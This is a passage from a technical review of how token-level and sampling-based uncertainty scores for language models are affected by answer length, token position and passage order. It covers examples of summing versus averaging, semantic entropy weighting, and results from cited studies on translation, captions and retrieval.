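| Short, wrong | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Long, correct | 30 tokens at 0.95 | 1.54 | 0.051 | 0.95 |
| Long, wrong | 29 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.050 | 0.30 |

The sum ranks the correct answer as the most doubtful of the three, so as the operator raises the threshold from zero, the system starts to show the short wrong answer first, then the long wrong one, and finally the correct one. At a threshold of 1, coverage is one third and selective risk is 100%. The AUROC is 0, which is worse than guessing.

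Averaging correctly flags the short answer as doubtful but ranks the long wrong answer as the safest, so the AUROC is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the system shows both long answers, one of which is wrong. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it removes the correct answer before the wrong one.

The uncertain token in the long wrong answer adds 1.20 to the sum but only 0.04 to the average. The other 29 tokens are slightly more predictable than those in the correct answer, which is enough to offset it in the average. If the wrong answer had only ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.30, its average would be 0.13 and it would rank as more uncertain than the correct answer. Once it reaches 29 tokens, it ranks as less uncertain.

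Ranking the three answers by their lowest token probability puts them in the right order. Any cutoff between 0.50 and 0.95 shows the correct answer and withholds the other two, so the AUROC is 1.

In real answers, the minimum token score depends on length, as it does in speech recognition. If each harmless token independently has a 1% chance of falling below the cutoff, a correct answer of three tokens has a 3% chance of being withheld. The chance is 26% for 30 tokens and 95% for 300. The minimum also does not reflect how many tokens are doubtful. An answer with one token at 0.30 scores worse than an answer with ten tokens at 0.35, although the second may contain several independent guesses.

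A sum of token scores, unlike an average, reflects how much uncertain content the model produces. *TRE* (2026) prefers sums for this reason, arguing that the risk of a false statement depends on both the amount of uncertain content and how uncertain each token is. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at each step, and sums the entropies of the tokens filled in together.

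Some detectors try to limit these weaknesses by combining scores or scoring shorter spans of text. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) starts from mean token entropy but also gives a trained detector the highest values in the answer, since one spike can mark an invented fact in an otherwise confident reply. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses the maximum token entropy within a short span as one of its baselines. A four-token name has far fewer chances of a harmless spike than an essay, so restricting the maximum to such spans should remove much of the effect of length on the score.

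### Normalised and unnormalised scores in translation and speech

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tested the effect of dividing by length. They trained ten English–German translation models from different random starting points and six speech recognisers on LibriSpeech audiobooks, then pooled the probabilities within each group. They gradually replaced outputs with the human references, starting with the most uncertain, and summarised the gain in quality as a prediction-rejection ratio (PRR).

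| Test material | Summed score | Averaged score | Summed token entropy | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | 0.563 | 0.685 | 0.488 | 0.647 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 0.544 | 0.760 | 0.496 | 0.735 |
| Meetings | 0.266 | 0.668 | 0.063 | 0.579 |
| News translation | 0.307 | 0.466 | 0.202 | 0.299 |

Normalisation helped everywhere, and most of all on the meetings, where summed token entropy was almost useless. Utterances in meetings range from a single "yeah" to a long explanation, so differences in length probably outweigh the rest of the signal there.

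Malinin and Gales's quality measure also favours averages. They scored each transcript by its word error rate, which is already divided by length, so an averaged score has an advantage in predicting it. These results therefore don't show that averaging would be better for spoken commands, where every word has to be right.

For translation, the averaged score also did much better than mean token entropy (0.466 against 0.299). Malinin and Gales attribute this to entropy also counting the probabilities of words the models could have written but didn't.

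They also tested whether the scores could detect inputs unlike the training data. Normalisation usually helped here too. The AUROC of the score based on output probabilities rose from 0.898 to 0.979 for telling meetings from audiobooks. The translation models' AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.741 for telling transcripts of spoken English from written news.

French sentences were the exception. When the English–German models received them, the AUROC of the entropy score was 0.637 without length normalisation and 0.271 with it. A value below 0.5 means the normalised score usually rated French as less uncertain than English. The models tended to copy the French words straight into the output with high confidence. Malinin and Gales think the result arises because long sentences give the models more chances to fail to copy a word. The models disagree strongly about such a word, and dividing by length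 masks the disagreement. If they are right, the low AUROC with normalisation is an example of dilution in a real system.

Malinin and Gales present French as the only exception, but their results for German input show a weaker version of the same pattern. The entropy score was worse than guessing at detecting German, with an AUROC of 0.449 without normalisation and 0.408 with it. Scores that measure disagreement between the models did much better, and normalisation improved them, in the best case from 0.858 to 0.892.

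### Measured trends with length

The clearest measurements of how these scores change with length come from Vashurin and colleagues in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, the study that fitted straight lines to scores and quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slopes were:

| Task | Quality | Summed score | Averaged score | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 2014 | −0.03 | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
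| German–English translation, 2019 | −0.18 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | −0.28 | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.06 | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

Quality here means COMET for translation, accuracy for arithmetic and, for summaries, AlignScore, which measures how well a summary agrees with its article. Vashurin and colleagues rescaled all the quantities, so the signs of the slopes are easier to compare than their exact sizes.

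None of the three scores tracks quality on every task. On arithmetic, accuracy falls with length, so uncertainty should rise. The summed score does rise, but both averages fall. Longer summaries agree slightly better with their articles, so uncertainty should fall slightly, but the averages fall steeply and the sum rises. The trends went in the same directions on both tasks for a second model, Gemma 2 9B.

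In translation, across eight test sets and three models, the summed score always rose with length, with slopes from 0.20 to 0.63. Mean token entropy always fell, with slopes from −0.06 to −0.24. The averaged score fell in nearly every case and was otherwise flat. Dilution could explain part of the fall. Models also tend to be more confident in later tokens, which lowers the average even when no particular token contains the answer. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found this tendency in long responses.

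Vashurin and colleagues conclude that translation quality is largely independent of length. They measured quality with three automatic metrics, and 47 of the 72 resulting slopes against length differ significantly from zero. The quality slopes are small compared with those of the summed score. The claim is weaker when quality is compared with the averaged scores, because their slopes are much smaller than the summed score's and many of the quality slopes are about as large.

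In Finnish–English translation by Llama, mean token entropy fell with length at a slope of −0.08. Quality was flat when measured by COMET (−0.02), which would make the fall in entropy a bias. But quality rose when measured by XCOMET (0.07), so some of the fall may have reflected better translations. The evidence that sums are biased in translation is strong, but whether averages are also biased depends on which quality metric we trust.

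An operator also can't judge from a steep slope how badly a score ranks outputs. Vashurin and colleagues computed the PRR of each score. On Finnish–English, with Llama and COMET, the summed score had a PRR of only 0.19, compared with 0.52 for the averaged score and 0.54 for mean token entropy. But the summed score had the highest PRR of the three on the 2019 German–English set (0.46, against 0.41 and 0.42) and the 2014 Russian–English set (0.45, against 0.37 and 0.41). COMET quality fell most with length on these two sets, so the sum's penalty on long translations probably helped its ranking somewhat. The same reversal occurred with Gemma on both sets, but not with the third model, EuroLLM 9B.

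The reversal disappears when the same Llama translations are rated with MetricX instead of COMET. Both averages then beat the sum on all eight test sets. On the 2019 German–English set, PRR was 0.23 for the sum, 0.39 for the averaged score and 0.43 for mean token entropy. An operator could therefore choose the sum based on COMET but an average based on MetricX, even with the same model and translations.

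The three scores performed about equally well on arithmetic and summaries, even though their slopes differed in direction. With Llama, the PRRs on GSM8K were 0.32 for the sum, 0.30 for the averaged score and 0.34 for mean token entropy. On XSum they were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.36. Two scores with opposite biases can therefore have similar overall results even though one causes long outputs to be withheld and the other short ones.

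Whether token scores are added or averaged matters least when all the answers are short. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compares raw and length-normalised probabilities inside a score that also measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On five image question-answering datasets with short answers, the two versions differed by at most 0.01 in AUROC, and neither was consistently better.

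## How a token's position changes its entropy

Token entropy usually falls as a model generates an answer. This lowers the average entropy of long answers even without dilution, in which many predictable tokens outweigh an uncertain one in the average.

### Why later tokens are more certain

A model predicts its first token from the prompt alone. By the fiftieth, it also has forty-nine tokens of its own text, which narrow down the topic, the grammar and much of the vocabulary. An answer about where a woman studied could open with "She", "After school" or her name. Once the text reads "She studied law at the University of", the main choice left is the place.

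*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty at a given token: which claim to make next (such as a person's graduation year or their field of study), how to word it, and the fact itself. Only the third suggests a factual error. The other two are probably greatest near the start, before the structure is set, so high entropy on an opening word is weak evidence of a mistake.

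Gupta and colleagues plotted the average probability of the generated token at each position in translations between French and English by FLAN-T5 Base, a small language model. The average rises with position. They use this rise to explain why one of their scores, the 0.8 quantile of the token log-probabilities, tends to defer short translations. Most tokens in a short translation come from the uncertain opening, so even its more confident tokens have fairly low probabilities. The curve may exaggerate the effect of position, because its later points average over only the longer translations.

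Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, avoided this problem by using text samples of equal length. They gave language models real web pages and measured the negative log-probability of each actual next token. The average kept falling up to the longest context they tested, about 10,000 characters. With more context, a growing share of tokens became almost certain, and the rest also became somewhat more predictable. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average entropy. For poems, however, the curve seemed to level off.

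Real text shows what a reader can predict, but abstention systems score text that the model wrote itself. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of such text, which is the exponential of the mean token entropy:

$$B = e^{\bar H}$$

A model that always chooses evenly between four tokens has a branching factor of 4. In most of Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama models, the branching factor fell as the output grew. They then replaced the text the model had already written and measured how its later choices changed. They attribute most of the decline to the model conditioning on its own output, regardless of the task. Unexpected text can push the branching factor back up.

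Training a model to follow instructions and hold conversations also lowers the entropy from which the decline starts. It reduced the branching factor two to five times overall and as much as tenfold at the start of an output, for example from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to a drop in entropy from 2.48 to 0.18 nats. A chat model's entropy therefore has much less room to fall than its base model's.

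### What a falling profile does to an average

Suppose the entropy of the token at position $t$ is always

$$H_t = 0.2 + 0.8^{\,t-1}$$

The first token has an entropy of 1.2 nats, the fifth 0.61, and later tokens approach 0.2. The mean over an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$\bar H(L) = 0.2 + \frac{1 - 0.8^{L}}{0.2\,L}$$

The mean token entropy is 0.87 nats for a 5-token answer, 0.45 for 20 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Entropy at each position is the same in all three answers, so the first five tokens of the 50-token answer also average 0.87. With a threshold of 0.5 nats on the mean, the system would withhold every answer of up to 16 tokens and show every longer one, solely because of length. Summing the entropies instead reverses the bias, since the total is 4.4 nats for 5 tokens and 15.0 for 50.

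The practical effect depends on the model. The profile falls from about 3.3 effective choices to about 1.2. A chat model that starts at 1.2 choices could lose at most 0.18 nats of entropy, so its averages would vary less with length in absolute terms. But its averages would also be lower and closer together, and an operator would need a lower threshold, so even a small fall could decide whether the system shows an answer.

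The entropy profile alone gives no reason to think that short answers are wrong more often, which would justify their higher average entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that uncertainty about phrasing raises mean token entropy just as uncertainty about the answer does. In a five-word reply, the first word has a fifth of the weight in that mean.

### How a model becomes sure of its own mistake

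Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, show that confidence also increases within hallucinations, passages that are false or that the source text doesn't support. This makes the increase more harmful than if it appeared only in correct text. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators have marked the hallucinated spans. The responses came from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, with about 1,400 to 2,000 such spans per model. Snel and Oh recomputed the models' output scores, grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position in the span, and measured how well each group could be told apart from ordinary tokens.

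Entropy detected the first token of a hallucinated span with an AUROC close to 0.8 for all four models. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so entropy was little better than chance at detecting most of the tokens in a typical hallucination. The pattern was similar whether the span was the first in its response or a later one.

Suppose a model is asked who designed a bridge and spreads its probability across several engineers. If it writes "Isambard", the words "Kingdom Brunel" are almost certain to follow, whether or not Brunel designed the bridge. The entropy at "Kingdom" is therefore low, because it measures only uncertainty about how to continue the name. The uncertainty about the engineer appears in the entropy one word earlier, at "Isambard".

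*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) describes this with a simplified model that writes only true (T) or false (F) tokens, each depending on the one before. The probability that token $i$ is true is

$$P(t_i = T) = P(T \mid T)\,P(t_{i-1} = T) + P(T \mid F)\,P(t_{i-1} = F)$$

Ordinary generation provides only $P(T \mid T)$, the probability that a token is true given that the previous token was true. Suppose the previous token has a 60% chance of being true, and the next token is true 95% of the time after a true token and 10% of the time after a false one. The next token's overall chance of being true is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61, but a detector that relies on the conditional probability would use 0.95.

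*LoRU* (2026) tested how earlier text affects a model's confidence on questions that take two steps to answer. It kept the second step fixed and varied whether the first answer was correct, nearly correct or far from correct. In 63.7% of 1,042 cases, the model was more confident in the same second answer when the first step was in its context than when it was not. The effect on confidence did not differ reliably between correct first answers and those far from correct.

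Averaging entropy over a hallucinated span dilutes its one informative token, but a peak in entropy is far from proof of an error. With an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold could catch 70% of first hallucinated tokens and wrongly flag 25% of ordinary ones. That would mean about 36 false alarms in a 150-token response with one seven-token hallucination. Snel and Oh found that the detectability of the first hallucinated token varied widely between responses, and they present their work as an analysis rather than a working detector. The opening token of a response also causes false alarms. Its scores were unusual whether or not it was hallucinated, so they excluded it when comparing hallucinated spans with ordinary text.

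### Position as a shortcut in image captions

In image captions, a word's position can itself predict whether it is wrong. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, asked six open models to describe 5,000 photographs in detail. An automatic checker compared the objects in each caption with a list of what the photograph contained. The researchers tested seven ways of detecting mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph, scoring the first token of each object's first mention.

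Two of the detectors, the token's negative log-probability and its entropy, use only the model's output probabilities. The other five use the model's internal workings. One measures how well the image representation alone predicts the object. CL and GLSim measure the similarity between the internal representations of the word and the image. The last two use attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier material when it writes a token. SVAR adds up the word's attention to the image, and PAS adds up its attention to the caption so far.

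Chen and colleagues compared all seven with a baseline that ignores both the image and the wording. It simply counts how many tokens into the caption the object appears and treats later objects as more suspicious. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Entropy | Position only | Attention to the image (SVAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.736 | 0.832 | 0.814 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.734 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
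| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.813 |

Position beat entropy on all six models and came close to SVAR, the best detector on average. Its lead over entropy was less consistent on the area under the precision-recall curve. Position averaged 0.455 and entropy 0.422, but entropy was slightly better on Qwen3VL and Gemma. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that position is also a strong baseline for detecting faulty reasoning steps, though this is partly because the test counts every step after the first mistake as faulty.

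Objects mentioned later in a caption are wrong more often, for two plausible reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest that models describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later. Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, argue that the image influences the model less as the caption grows, so the model relies more on what usually appears in such text. In their measurements, the probability of words for real objects fell over the caption, while the probability of words for hallucinated objects rose. Probability-based scores therefore make late mistakes look safer than early ones, even though mistakes are more common late in the caption.

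Objects mentioned late in these captions are wrong more often, so position is informative, but a detector that relies on it can fail when the order of the description changes. To find out which detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues edited the captions. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the preceding sentences and recomputed the scores. This moves the object earlier but also removes information. As a control, they replaced the preceding sentences with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The filler also removes most of the information but leaves the object roughly where it was. A detector that relies purely on position should give a lower score after the deletion and almost the same score after the replacement.

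With LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in score for SVAR and 98% for PAS, the two attention-based detectors. Of the two similarity-based detectors, GLSim depended substantially on position (67%) and CL only a little (20%). In the three newer models, Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma, the detectors that use internal signals depended less directly on position.

Negative log-probability and entropy did not depend on this shortcut. When an object moved to an earlier position, they either stayed about the same or rose, and a rise made the object look more suspicious. About 46% of the rise in negative log-probability came from position alone, while entropy responded more to the lost information. Chen and colleagues suggest that these scores measure how well a word fits the preceding text. A "bowl" is less predictable without the sentence about the kitchen table, even if the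 photograph clearly shows a bowl. The edit shows in individual captions what the falling curves show on average, that a model tends to be less certain of a word when it has less text before it.

A second test replaced the photograph with a plain grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that uses the photograph should then do no better than chance, and entropy and negative log-probability fell to chance or below. SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance with both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, which suggests that these two detectors had hardly been using the photograph. However, SVAR lost performance with Qwen3VL and Gemma.

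Chen and colleagues also changed the order of objects directly by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, which could be useful in an application that describes scenes to blind people. To keep the comparison fair, they used only objects that appeared in both the original and the reordered captions. Hallucinated objects appeared much earlier in the reordered captions. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, and position alone was no better than the probability-based scores. The drop was smaller with the three newer models.

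Entropy is therefore a weak detector in ordinary captions, but its weakness differs from that of the attention-based detectors, and it adds information they lack. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding entropy and negative log-probability to a detector trained on position and the five internal signals raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.66 to 0.71. The researchers tested only fairly small models and only mentions of objects missing from the image. Their checker also matches words without regard to context, so it would count "people" as a hallucination if a caption called an empty park a great place for people to relax.

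### Where the relevant passage stands in the prompt

Position in the prompt can also matter. Many systems put several retrieved documents in the prompt, and models often use a passage better in some positions than in others. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) put one relevant passage at the top, middle or bottom of a list of otherwise random passages. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 2,000 questions in each of five languages, and another language model judged the answers. They use "entropy" to mean the averaged score of the answer.

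Llama was most accurate when the relevant passage came first, but its averaged score did not reliably reflect this:

| Language | Accuracy, passage first | Accuracy, passage last | Averaged score, first | Averaged score, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| Russian | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| German | 0.628 | 0.522 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| Hindi | 0.523 | 0.392 | 0.286 | 0.280 |
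| Vietnamese | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.278 | 0.303 |

In English, Russian and Vietnamese, uncertainty rose when accuracy fell, as it should. In German, uncertainty fell slightly even though accuracy fell by more than ten points, and Hindi showed the same pattern, but weaker. Qwen was usually more accurate with the relevant passage last, but its averaged score was lowest with the passage first (tied for lowest in Vietnamese). These differences were tiny, at most 0.012 nats per token. Position had a consistently significant effect on the score across both models only in German and Vietnamese.

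The German result may reflect the prompt's relevance labels rather than position. The figures combine three versions of the prompt, one of which labelled every passage as irrelevant, including the relevant one. The instructions told the model to say it had no answer if no passage was relevant enough. Accuracy and averaged uncertainty scores were both lowest with this version, probably because the models declined with great confidence. Llama's German accuracy with this version fell from 0.485 with the relevant passage first to 0.307 with it last, so an increase in confident refusals could have lowered both accuracy and uncertainty. Without relevance labels, Llama's German accuracy fell only from 0.719 to 0.646.

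Menschikov and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that uncertainty should rise when the relevant passage is in a position that the model's attention favors. They model attention as a weighted mix of a content-dependent part and a position-dependent part, and assume that the positional part always points to the first token, in every layer. If the positional part dominates, the internal representations of all tokens become similar, attention spreads evenly, and the entropy of the attention weights rises.

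These assumptions are strong. Menschikov and colleagues acknowledge that representations would not collapse completely in a real model, and that they haven't established a link between the entropy of attention and uncertainty about the output. Qwen's preference for late passages also fits poorly with the assumption that attention goes to the first token. Llama's results in English, Russian and Vietnamese show the opposite pattern, with uncertainty lowest when the passage was in the model's preferred position.

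The measurements are a stronger reason for caution than the theory. Reordering the retrieved documents may change the error rate substantially while barely changing the averaged score. A threshold chosen with the best document first could then let through more wrong answers once the order changes, even though the system still answers about the same share of questions.

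## What sampling several answers corrects and what it inherits

A system can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. If ten answers name the same city in different words, only the phrasing is uncertain, but if they name four different cities, the model probably can't answer the question reliably. Semantic entropy, the best-known score based on this idea, removes much of the uncertainty that comes from wording. But answer length can still affect the score through the weight given to each answer and the test for whether two answers match.

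### From ten answers to one score

Suppose a developer samples ten answers from an office assistant to the question "Where is today's meeting?" Five are "Room twelve upstairs". The other five are twelve-word sentences such as "It has been moved to the small hall across the road today". If each word is one token and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.8 in every answer, each short answer has probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and each long one has probability 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07.

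Predictive entropy is the average of the summed scores. These are 0.67 for a short answer and 2.68 for a long one, so the estimate is 1.67 nats. It inherits the length bias of the summed scores. If the answers naming room twelve were also twelve words long, the estimate would rise to 2.68, although the model would be no less sure about the place. Dividing each score by its length first, as Malinin and Gales proposed, gives 0.22 in both cases. But it would also give 0.22 if all ten answers named the same room with the same token probabilities, so normalised entropy does not detect the disagreement here.

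Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning first. A second model, the entailment model, tests pairs of answers for mutual entailment, which holds when each answer follows from the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* puts the question in front of each answer for this test, since "Paris" on its own states nothing. The algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new one. The system then gives each group $g$ a weight $w_g$, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and computes

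$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{g} w_g \ln w_g$$

In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty*, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33 nats.

The rescaling step comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 estimator instead averages the negative logarithms of the groups' probabilities, weighting every group equally. *Semantic Uncertainty* calls this estimator unbiased, but in the Paris example it gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 nats once all three wordings have appeared, because London counts as much as Paris. The estimate also rises when all the answers get longer, because every group's probability shrinks. Rescaling cancels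 any shrinkage that the groups share, so only differences in length between groups can distort the weights.

Sampling also reduces one effect of position. In the bridge example, only the first word of the engineer's name showed the model's uncertainty. Each new sample starts before that word, so an unsure model should give different names, which will form separate groups wherever they appear in the answer.

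The gain from grouping can be large. Farquhar and colleagues asked six open models for one-sentence answers to five sets of questions. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised predictive entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* found smaller gains on shorter answers from an older model, OPT-30B. AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.828 on TriviaQA and from 0.753 to 0.767 on CoQA, where the model is given a passage containing the answers. Full sentences leave more room for paraphrase, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and questions differed too.

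### Three ways to weigh a group

A group's weight can come from the raw probabilities of its sampled answers, from their length-normalised probabilities, or from a simple count. For the meeting question, the three give:

| Weighting | Each short answer | Each long answer | Group weights | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Length-normalised | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |
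| Counting | 1 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 |

Raw weighting makes the model look fairly sure of room twelve, even though half its answers name the hall. The model names the hall that often because it has seven long ways to say so, each with a probability of about 0.07. Together they add up to about 0.48, nearly as much as the single short wording for room twelve. Likely wordings already turn up more often in the sample, so weighting each one by its probability counts that probability twice and gives too little weight to a meaning spread over many long sentences.

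Raw weighting can also overstate the entropy. If nine of the ten answers named the hall and one named room twelve, counting would give 0.33 nats and raw weighting would give 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, a system using raw weights would answer when the model is evenly split and abstain when nine of ten answers agree.

Raw weighting is still in use. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic entropy with raw weights. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a variant that replaces the entailment test with distances between numerical representations of the answers.

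Length-normalised values avoid this problem, but like other averaged scores, they are not probabilities of answers. The values of the five long answers add up to 4. Because such totals can exceed 1, Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group weights to add up to 1, but the rescaled weights still don't estimate how often the model would give each meaning.

Dilution also biases normalised weights towards long answers. Suppose half the samples say "Mars" and half say "Jupiter is known as the Red Planet", and each answer's first word has probability 0.5 and any later words are certain. The normalised values are 0.50 and 0.91, so Jupiter gets 64% of the weight. The entropy hardly changes, at 0.65 nats compared with 0.69 from counting samples, because geometric means differ much less between answers than raw probabilities do.

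Counted semantic entropy needs no token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models whose providers withhold them. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their normalised version. Raveendran and colleagues report results for Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama 2 7B on five sets of short-answer questions. The AUROCs of probability-weighted and counted semantic entropy differed by at most 0.013, and neither was higher in all ten tests.

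The weighted version did better in all ten tests on a second measure, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them. The gains were only 0.003 to 0.024, and breaking ties could be one cause of them. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so counting gives many questions the same score, and weights based on probabilities separate them.

Normalisation also made little difference to the ranking in a related score for models that take images, audio or video. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, sample $k$ answers and compute

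$$V = U + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i)$$

$U$ measures how widely the answers spread in the model's internal representation, $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and $\alpha$ balances the two parts. Among the image datasets with short answers, the AUROC gap between the raw and normalised versions was largest on questions about radiology images (0.802 raw, 0.792 normalised).

Normalisation barely changed the ranking but had a larger effect on calibration. Lau and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and measured its average distance from the actual error rate. Normalisation raised this distance from 0.038 to 0.062 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.042 to 0.019 on another. An operator who switches between the normalised and unnormalised scores should therefore set the threshold again.

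These results are weak evidence about long answers. For reasoning tasks whose outputs average 1,740 tokens, Lau and colleagues report only the normalised version, which they recommend for long outputs because raw probabilities become extremely small. At an average token probability of 0.95, an output of that length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. Every $1-p_i$ is then practically 1, so the second part of the score is the same for every question.

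### Too few groups or too many

Counting samples removes token probabilities from the score, but length can still change the number of groups. Short answers leave little room for disagreement, so all the samples may fall into one group, which makes the entropy zero however the samples are weighted.

Ma and colleagues separately examined questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of these in a set of factual questions in Chinese and 25% in TriviaQA, while ERNIE-21B-A3B was wrong on 23% and 14%. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC among them is 0.5. Even if an operator set the threshold to zero, the lowest value at which the system still answers any questions, Qwen3-8B's selective risk on the Chinese questions would be 44%.

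To separate these cases, Ma and colleagues use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This raised the AUROC among single-group questions to between 0.59 and 0.67. Their score averages the logits over each answer's tokens, so dilution could weaken it on long answers. They caution that the standard training objective does not determine the scale of the logits, so logits are an imperfect measure of what a model knows.

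Ten long answers can agree on the main point and still form ten groups, because mutual entailment fails when one answer contains a detail that another lacks. If entropy is computed from the share of answers in each group, it is then ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. All questions that reach this maximum get the same score, even if they differ in difficulty.

Sampled answers split into more groups as they get longer, which raises entropy even when the model is equally consistent about each detail. If two answers agree on each detail 90% of the time, independently of the other details, then answers with ten details match 35% of the time and answers with twenty match only 12% of the time. Part of this rise in entropy is informative, since an answer with more details has more chances to contain an error. The rest is length bias, because answers also fail to match when they merely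 leave out different things.

One missing detail can be enough for a correct answer to be flagged as unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues describe this happening with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year, so the algorithm put them in separate groups.

The format of the question can matter more than the length of the answer, however. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers from each of twelve models that take images and counted the groups the answers formed. The averages were 1.4 and 2.3 groups on two multiple-choice sets, and 5.6 for short answers in the models' own words. When the same free-form questions came with an instruction to respond in full, the average was 5.5, so longer answers did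 not split into more groups. In these tests, answers collapsed into very few groups mostly on multiple-choice questions, and long answers typically formed well below the maximum of ten.

The entailment model is another source of error. *Semantic Uncertainty* used a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model agreed with human labels on about 93% of 300 samples from TriviaQA and 95% of 300 from CoQA. Those answers were brief, so this is weak evidence of how well the model compares paragraphs. The entropy rises if the model misses a match and splits a group, and falls if it wrongly merges two meanings.

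The entailment model's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar text. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes the output more random, OPT-30B often produced nonsensical combinations of words on CoQA. The entailment model was then right only 61% of the time, and semantic entropy did worse than length-normalised predictive entropy. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 as the entailment model because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements. Their main tests still used single sentences, averaging 96 characters.

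Farquhar and colleagues split longer passages, such as biographies, into claims rather than comparing whole texts. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions.

On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score had a higher AUROC than two methods that ask the model whether a claim is true. But when the researchers rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with one of those methods than with this score. The procedure keeps the compared answers short, but anyone accepting or rejecting a whole biography must still combine the claim scores, and so must again choose between a sum and an average.

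### What a small sample misses

Even with perfect grouping, counting a small sample underestimates the entropy on average. Some meanings never turn up, and chance makes the shares of the others look more uneven than they are. If a model is equally likely to give any of several meanings, ten samples produce these estimates:

| Possible meanings | True entropy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
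| 10 | 2.30 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.24 |

The shortfall grows with the number of meanings. Long answers can usually differ in more ways than short ones, so their estimates probably fall short by more. This offsets some of the rise in entropy that splitting causes in long answers. The shortfall also makes the most uncertain questions hard to tell apart. The true entropies for 10 and 100 meanings differ by 2.30 nats, but the average estimates differ by only 0.47.

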